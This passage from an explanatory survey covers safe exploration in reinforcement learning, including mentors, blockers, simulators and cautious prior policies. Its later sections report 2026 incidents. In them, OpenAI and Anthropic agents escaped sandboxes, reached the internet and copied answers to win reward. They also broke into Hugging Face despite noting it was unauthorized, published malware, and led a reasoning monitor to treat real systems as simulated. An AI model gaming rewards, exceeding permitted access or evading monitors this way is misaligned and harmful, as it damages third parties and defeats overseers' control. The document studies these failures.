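The mentor must avoid every trap and must take the best action in each state with at least some minimum probability. The agent then does nearly as well as the best policy, even if the mentor does not. If the designer raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999, the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead instead of 100. Kosoy's bound on the total reward lost then grows about 32-fold, while the bound on the number of delegations grows only about threefold.

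The proof requires a finite number of states and an agent that observes the state exactly at every step. Cohen, Catt and Hutter could not use the same rule for Mentee because, in the general environments they consider, the same situation may never occur twice.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many states by letting the agent carry over what it learned in similar ones. Each state is a point in a space with n dimensions, and nearby points represent similar situations. At each step, the agent does the following:

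1. It predicts what the mentor would do, using the mentor's earlier answers.
2. Among the unfamiliar states where it asked for help before, it finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It still asks at random now and then, to improve its predictions.

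In step 2, the agent has to compare its situation with similar ones in which the mentor took the same action it is considering. If a car has only seen the mentor brake near a certain point, it has not learned that accelerating there is safe.

The main assumption, called local generalisation, is that using the mentor's advice from a nearby state raises the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a similar 3.1 mm spot.

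Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that enters hell while its mentor enters heaven loses reward on every later step. They prove that over T steps, the agent's total loss and its number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, so the average loss per step and the rate of asking both tend to 0, even though the environment may contain traps and never resets.

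The proof starts from an easy problem and turns its solution into solutions for harder ones. For one dimension and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, it works roughly like this:

- If the agent only has to predict the mentor's actions, and learns the right answer every time, known algorithms make very few mistakes. Call it one.
- Suppose it learns the answer only when it asks, and asks at random on one step in 32. The bound rises to 32 mistakes.
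- The agent acts alone only within 0.001 of a familiar state, so each mistake adds at most about 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is about 0.03.
- An agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor also ends up in similar states. Its total loss of reward is therefore at most about a million times 0.03, or roughly 32,000.

The agent asks about 32,000 questions. With ten dimensions instead of one, the same formula gives about 530,000, more than one for every two steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it has to measure distances between states perfectly.

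Unlike Mentee, this agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never uses its reward, so it has no incentive to outperform the mentor by flooding the storeroom. The guarantee would even cover the owner's loss if the agent could see the pipe and the storeroom. Plaut and colleagues list total observability among their limiting assumptions.

### Holding back when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent observes a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it already has. That policy works well in one familiar situation but may do anything elsewhere. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. When the agent abstains, it does not find out what reward it would have received for acting.

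If the average distance of situations from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. This rules out the usual practice of trying every action at least once.

Caution doesn't always work either. Suppose L = 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all at distance 1,000 from the familiar one. In one possible world, acting always earns 1. In another, it always earns 1 − 1,000 = −999. An agent that never acts misses out on 1,000 in the first world, and one that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. Liaw and Plaut prove that in such a case no algorithm can make its loss grow more slowly than the number of steps.

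The paper's own algorithm experiments only within a trusted region around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. The region has radius ln T for a run of T steps. For a million steps, the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a single trial loses at most about 14. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and records the average reward for acting in each. It acts in a cell until even an optimistic estimate of that average is negative, then abstains there permanently. The average loss per step tends to 0 for any fixed distribution of situations.

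This agent does learn by doing damage, but it can make up for any single mistake over a long enough run, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge. The model has no traps, because each situation is drawn independently of what the agent did before. The method also requires abstaining to be safe, which it isn't for a car on a winding road.

### When a dangerous state looks familiar

Only Mentee's theory allows for hidden state in general. The other guarantees require the agent to observe the state, or at least everything that systematically affects the results of its actions.

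| Method | What the agent must observe | What the mentor's choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Only its own history | The same history |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The exact state | The exact state |
| Plaut and colleagues | The exact state, and distances between states | The exact state |
| Liaw and Plaut | The situation, and the reward after acting | No mentor |

A rule based on distance fails under perceptual aliasing. The pump's gauge reads the same whether the pipe is clear or blocked, so the distance between the two cases is zero. Local generalisation would then require advice for a clear pipe to be equally safe for a blocked one. No value of L makes this true, so the guarantee does not apply. The controller would ask about its first gauge reading and then treat every later one as familiar, asking again only when it asks at random.

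The designers could define the state as the last ten readings instead of only the latest. That might help if the history contained a warning sign, but the state space would then have ten dimensions, so the agent would have to ask more questions.

The mentor-free agent would do no better with the controller's original reward, because it would receive 10 for every run and never learn to abstain. If the reward included the owner's losses, running the pump would average −10, and the agent would leave it off after enough floods.

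An agent can also miss a visible warning. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. They then moved the coin and let the agent ask a second agent, trained on the new levels, for help whenever it was unsure what to do.

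Across 1,000 levels, the agent rarely asked for help when it met the misplaced coin. It mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall. This worked better than never asking but worse than asking at random moments. Asking when unusual images, or unusual activity inside the agent's network, were detected did only about as well as asking at random.

To see how much better a rule for asking could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the new levels to decide when to ask. The program that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent network's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent. This suggested to Trinh and colleagues that the network did not represent the coin at all, since the agent could succeed in training just by going right.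 A familiarity test can therefore fail even when the agent's observations are complete, if the test relies on a representation that leaves out the danger.

In *ASK in the Dark*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested asking for help in an environment the agent could only partly see. The agent had to cross four rooms on a 19-by-19 grid but could see only a 7-by-7 area. When it was unsure which action to take, it consulted a small language model.

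Without help, the agent succeeded in 53% of 100 test episodes. A helper that received only the agent's current view changed the agent's action on at most 1% of steps, and success rose to 54 or 55%. When the helper also received the agent's past positions and actions and a map of the squares seen so far, success reached 70%, though the helper still changed the action on only 1 or 2% of steps. The improvement came from better use of what the agent had already seen, so it is not evidence that a helper could detect a blockage that no sensor had registered.

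The agent's uncertainty signal is also limited because it measures uncertainty about the action, not about the state, as Monteiro and colleagues point out. They still found it useful in their tasks, where they measured success and not damage. But a pump controller that earns 10 for every run would have no uncertainty about running the pump, even with a 20% chance that the pipe was blocked, so it would not ask for help.

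### What the mentor can see

If the mentor sees only the gauge, they can't warn the controller that the pipe is blocked this time. They can still share general knowledge. For example, a mentor who knows that one pipe in five is blocked could tell the controller to inspect the pipe before running the pump.

Questions are most valuable when the person asked knows the hidden fact. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an error bound for an agent that works for a particular user. If the agent never asks before acting, its expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of ambiguous occasions. If it asks k well-chosen questions, each with m possible answers, the chance of an error on such an occasion is at most m^(−k), so with three yes-or-no questions it is at most one in eight. Asking works here because users know their own wishes. The pump's owner doesn't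 know the state of the pipe, so asking the owner would not help unless somebody went to look.

A mentor who sees more than the agent can create a new danger. Suppose the owner stands beside the pipe, runs the pump when the pipe is clear and waits when it is blocked. The controller's record then shows the owner running the pump at the normal gauge reading and never causing a flood. Under Kosoy's rule, running the pump at that reading would count as safe. The controller would then run the pump without the owner and flood the storeroom one time in five.

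Mentee's theory does not cover this mentor either, because it assumes that the mentor chooses based on the same history that Mentee has. A mentor who knows where fixed traps lie satisfies this assumption, since that knowledge can be part of a fixed policy, but a mentor who looks into the pipe each time does not. The owner could avoid the problem by using the controller's own inspection before deciding, because the reading would then be part of the history.

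### What supervision costs

Mentors are useful only if someone has time to do the job. In an early experiment, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured the human time needed for a simpler arrangement, in which a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. For three Atari games, a person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over.

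In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play without a catastrophe. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the Blocker reduced deaths from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames. An earlier version had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen without being blocked. Dying there let it repeat the easy first level and score more points.

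Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time required as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over 4 hours of a person's time (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempt × 120 attempts). If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 frames, collecting the same number would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate was at least a year. The time needed rises as attempts become rarer because the person spends nearly all of it watching safe behaviour.

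"Trial without Error" used catastrophes that a person could see coming and prevent at the last moment, but a person can't tell that a pipe is blocked without checking it. If each check took five minutes and one in five found a blockage, collecting 120 examples of blockages would take about 50 hours. Even then, a Blocker (the classifier trained to imitate the person's interventions) could not learn from those examples if it received only the gauge reading, because the reading would be the same whether the pipe was blocked or clear.

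Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider blocking better than Mentee's approach if the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, because blocking interferes less with the agent. But a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous series of actions only because they would never think of it, and may not recognise the danger when an agent begins it. In that case, it is safer for the mentor to do the exploring.

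The person could save time by watching only when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. Saunders and colleagues warn that a program deciding when to call the person must do so before every new kind of catastrophe, unless it blocks the action itself. The CoinRun results suggest that this is hard.

Recent work with real robots has reduced how often a person must take control. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, an existing method in which an operator corrects the robot during training, the operator controlled 54% of the training steps on average, and 77% for the towel. Lin and colleagues automated most of the corrections, either by steering the arm back towards a successful demonstration or by following a plan written for the task. Human control fell to 0.77% of steps, and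 the average success rate after training rose from 84% to 90%.

The helpers and the person together still controlled 56% of the steps. The helpers also depended on knowledge that people had supplied. On the two tasks where Lin and colleagues removed the task plans and allowed no human correction, the robot never learned to succeed. The figure of 0.77% counts only the steps a person controlled, not the time spent watching. Someone still had to be ready to take over, mostly early in training, when exploration was most likely to lead the robot into unsafe states.

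## Exploring somewhere harmless first: simulators, earlier data and sandboxes

Engineers can often reduce the need for supervision by letting the agent make its early mistakes somewhere harmless, such as a simulator, or by first training it on records of earlier attempts at the job. The agent then begins real work with a policy that already avoids the dangers it has met. This helps only if the practice environment contains the dangers of the real one, which is hard to check when some of the state is hidden.

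### Practising in a simulator

A simulator is a program that calculates what each action would do. If the pump controller floods a simulated storeroom, nothing real is damaged.

Simulators also help agents with poor sensors, because the program must track the whole state in order to run and can therefore supply information that no sensor in the real building provides. Expert distillation depends on this information, but a controller that copies an expert who can see the pipe never learns to inspect it.

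Alternatively, the controller can practise with only the observations it will have in the building, while the simulator calculates the reward from the full simulated state. The controller loses 100 whenever the simulated storeroom floods, although it never observes the water. If it has enough memory to count readings, it can learn to wait until "clear" readings outnumber "blocked" ones by two, then follow that rule in the real building, which has no storeroom sensor.

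The rule is reliable only if the simulator's figures are right. Suppose the engineers set the inspection's accuracy at 85% in the simulator, but it is 65% in the real building. A lead of two "clear" readings then leaves a 6.8% chance of a blockage instead of 0.8%, and the controller floods the storeroom on 4.5% of occasions instead of 0.6%. Counting the owner's losses, the controller loses an average of 1.5 per occasion, whereas leaving the pump off would lose nothing. The controller cannot correct this while operating in the building because it has no evidence of the floods.

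Engineers who are unsure of a value in the simulator can vary it from one episode to the next, a technique called domain randomisation. A controller trained with inspection accuracy varying between 60% and 90% would at least have some experience of inspections that were only 60% accurate. The technique helps only with the values that engineers thought to vary.

### Keeping a cautious policy in reserve

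An agent trained in a simulator usually still has something to learn in the real world, because no simulator matches it exactly. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm called SOOPER that keeps an old policy in reserve while it learns a better one. The old policy, or prior policy, comes from a simulator or from recorded data. It may be slow or clumsy, but it has to be safe. Each step can have a cost, separate from the reward, and they define a policy as safe if its expected total discounted cost in an episode does not exceed a limit d.

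At step t, before taking an action a in state s, the agent calculates

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below d, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the prior policy's action.

For example, suppose the budget is 25 and a car has already used 12. If a fast route past an obstacle adds an estimated 9 after discounting, the total is 21 and the car can take it. If the estimate is 14, the total is 26, so the prior policy takes over and drives the long way round. The check therefore tests whether the prior policy could still keep the episode within budget afterwards. That matters for a machine like the gas turbine, where damage can become certain before it happens.

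The estimate is high because the agent raises it to account for its own uncertainty. It trains several neural networks on its past experience to predict what will happen next, and raises the estimated cost in proportion to how much their predictions differ. As the agent gathers data, the predictions converge, and in the experiments it used the prior policy less and less.

The agent does its riskier exploration inside this learned model. An imagined episode ends as soon as the check would hand control to the prior policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This encourages the agent to find routes that earn more reward without triggering the check. It also gets a bonus, similar to the one in R-max, for going where the networks disagree, but in the real environment the check overrides this bonus when the prior policy might not be able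 to recover.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. They also prove that the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They assume that the prior policy is safe, that the agent sees the state, that the environment changes smoothly apart from random noise, and that the truth always lies within the model's margin of uncertainty.

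A policy can keep its expected cost within the budget and still have accidents. If an accident has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, a policy that has an accident in one episode in 100 stays within the budget, but would have about ten accidents in 1,000 episodes. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter guarantees about particular states, and learning without resets, to future work.

SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, steering to a goal past hazards, and driving a race car. In each task, the prior policy was trained with somewhat different physics from the real test. The car's practice simulator, for instance, left out how the tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and no other method that stayed within budget clearly beat it. The safety measure was the highest average cost at any point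 in training, estimated from batches of 128 runs. This does not count violations, and the average could hide a few bad runs.

SOOPER also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre counted towards a safety limit, and counted more at higher speed. Starting from a simulator-trained policy, the car roughly doubled its reward over five repetitions of the experiment, and its collisions stayed within the limit on average. A version that started from about ten minutes of recorded driving also worked, though those recordings were of the car following the simulator-trained policy.

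### Learning to avoid failure first

In SOOPER, the prior policy already encodes something about the task. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) start with a policy that encodes only how to stay safe. They compare it to a hiker, who can explore an unfamiliar path because balance works the same way everywhere.

Engineers train the safety policy in a simulator, where they can start the machine in any position, including ones close to failure. A second policy then learns from scratch how to reach goals. At each step, the program estimates how long the safety policy would need to bring the machine back to a stable region, averaged over the worst 10% of cases. On a cart balancing a pole, the safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 steps and hands back control when it falls below 30. The safety policy also takes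 over if the machine is predicted to come too close to failure.

A mistake meant leaving the permitted range of positions or angles, which ended the episode. The cart made at most 27 mistakes in each of 12 training runs of 500,000 steps, and a simulated drone made at most 7 in each of nine runs of a million steps. Some runs had none. On the cart task, the protected agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary learner that made many more mistakes. With both thresholds set at 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals.

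All the cart's mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control, because it had taken over too late. Before a typical failure, the networks that estimated the risk gave very different estimates, which suggests that the safety policy had received little training in that position. The results also depended considerably on luck in the first phase, as one safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25.

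SOOPER acts more cautiously when it finds this kind of disagreement, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest adding something similar to their method. They also suggest letting the safety policy, which is currently fixed, keep learning during exploration. Their experiments were easier than SOOPER's in one respect, because both phases used the same simulated physics. A robot that moved from a simulator into a building would face any errors in the simulator as well as the same gaps in its practice.

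### What the practice environment leaves out

In some of SOOPER's tests, reality differed from practice in a quantity the agent couldn't observe directly, such as the length of the pole. But a longer pole swings differently, so the agent's predictions go wrong and it can correct them.

The storeroom is a harder case. Suppose the engineers simulate the pump and the pipe but leave the storeroom out. The simulator then never records a cost for running the pump, so the controller learns to run it every time. In the real building, everything it observes matches its predictions: the gauge reads normally, the reward is 10 and the recorded cost is 0. As it collects more data, the networks' predictions converge and SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty shrinks towards zero, while the storeroom floods one time in five. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the true costs lie outside the range the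 model allows, and the controller has no way to discover that the theorem doesn't apply.

Recorded data can have the same gap. A log of uninspected runs does not show the floods. If the operator in a log could see into the pipe, the log would mislead the controller just as a mentor standing beside it would.

Some robots can instead learn about a danger where they meet it. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that the safety filters used in reinforcement learning depend on a fairly accurate simulator. Their method is for robots that drive over unknown ground or push objects of unknown weight. Like SafeMDP, it starts from a small safe region and takes measurements to enlarge it, but it also allows for moves with random results. The robot has to know the probabilities of those results and see the full state, so this method would not find the storeroom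 either, though the owner could find it in a few minutes by walking along the pipe.

### Language-model agents in sandboxes

Language models that operate software do most of their practice in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions and limit their effects on the outside world. If an agent deletes every file in a sandbox, engineers can start a fresh copy, whereas the coding agents that destroyed people's files in 2025 were working on the originals.

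Training typically samples many attempts at each task, scores them, and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The agent explores because its choices are partly random. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one success to learn from. Random choices can also produce unwanted behaviour. If the agent takes a forbidden shortcut in one attempt in 10,000, it will do so about 100 times in a million attempts, and if the shortcut scores well, training makes it more common.

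The agent sees little beyond its instructions and the output of its commands. A login page on a practice network can look just like a real company's, so whether a system is real or part of the exercise can be hidden state. In Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP, it is part of the hidden environment M. An agent that has met only practice systems in training has good reason to expect another practice system, so its experience may mislead it when the system is real.

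Suppose a break-in is worth 1 on a practice machine and −1,000 on a real one. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the machine is real, the attempt is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

The agent should go ahead only if that chance is below about 0.1%, and otherwise check or stop. But if its reward is 1 in both cases, the answer doesn't affect its score, so like the pump controller, it has no reason to check.

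### OpenAI's training runs and the Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. Many of the practice environments were not supposed to allow internet access or contact between agents, but agents obtained both. OpenAI later examined one of these runs and found that agents had probed beyond the permitted bounds increasingly often as training went on, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

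This part does resemble the exploration described throughout, in that agents tried something, were rewarded, and did it more often. But they were sometimes aware of the rules. One agent, tasked with recreating a piece of software, obtained the original and submitted a copy for a high reward. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether this was allowed, then moved on with "We just need solve. Fine."

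The best-known incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were looking for answers to the test. They got onto the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data.

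Two features of the test made this more likely. First, it had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked hopeless. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Second, the agents could not see how OpenAI was grading them. Most had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they had read that the public version of the grader also checked the method, so in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version had no such check, so this further work did not improve their scores. Hidden state, in this case the scoring rule, therefore added to the damage, although the target was real either way.

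Some agents could tell that the target was real. In its reasoning, one agent identified Hugging Face as a third party, possibly outside the intended scope, and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." It then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Attacking a company after recognising it as an outsider is not an accident of exploration, and better information about the target might not have prevented it.

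### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real systems during security evaluations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the internet available. Anthropic said at the time that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

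In September, Anthropic revised that explanation after a closer study and reported a fourth incident, from January. It now thought that Claude's reasoning had leaned towards calling the internet a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates these incidents from a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

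| Agents | Training or evaluation | What they could tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research models, May and June | Training | At least one questioned whether its action was allowed |
| OpenAI models, July | Evaluation | Some recognised the target as a third party |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Evaluation | Called the environment a simulation despite clear evidence |
| Anthropic internal model | Evaluation | Tested whether it was real, got it wrong, later realised and stopped |
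| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evaluation | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the task |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluation | Only a preliminary assessment by September |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK test | Evaluation | Assessment still to come in September |

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. To test how much the model's belief about whether the systems were real mattered, researchers restarted it from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

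In several places, the model had responded to signs that the network was real by noting that its next step would work whether the network was real or simulated. We would expect an agent to reason this way if only completing the task counted, as in the example where a break-in is worth 1 either way. This does not prove that the model learned to reason this way in training.

Mythos 5's observations contained evidence that the system was real, but the model interpreted it badly. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same command outputs one at a time, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. The state was therefore not hidden in the way a blocked pipe is hidden from the gauge.

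Information would have helped more with Opus 4.7. The instructions had not specified which systems were in scope, and the model went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal model stopped once it identified its target as real, but this may have been chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

None of these models was learning during its evaluation, so the incidents are at most indirect evidence about exploration. Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as the runs went on.

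### Checking the sandbox from outside

The same hidden state complicates tests of whether later models would behave better. In a simulated version of an impossible security task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But when researchers recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the test to predict how they would behave on a real network.

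On August 18, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its reinforcement learning. The company said its safety standards "must stay ahead" of the risks of developing and testing more capable models (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), which also describes new monitoring rules. Under these rules, automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

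A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after it has acted, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Engineers can also check whether a sandbox is connected to the real internet, which an agent may have to guess from command outputs. ABC News notes that OpenAI's July incident was the only recently reported one in which a model escaped from a closed test. In the others, people had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended. Finding such incidents afterwards is harder. Anthropic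 missed the fourth in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records, and later scanned about 481 million to look for others.
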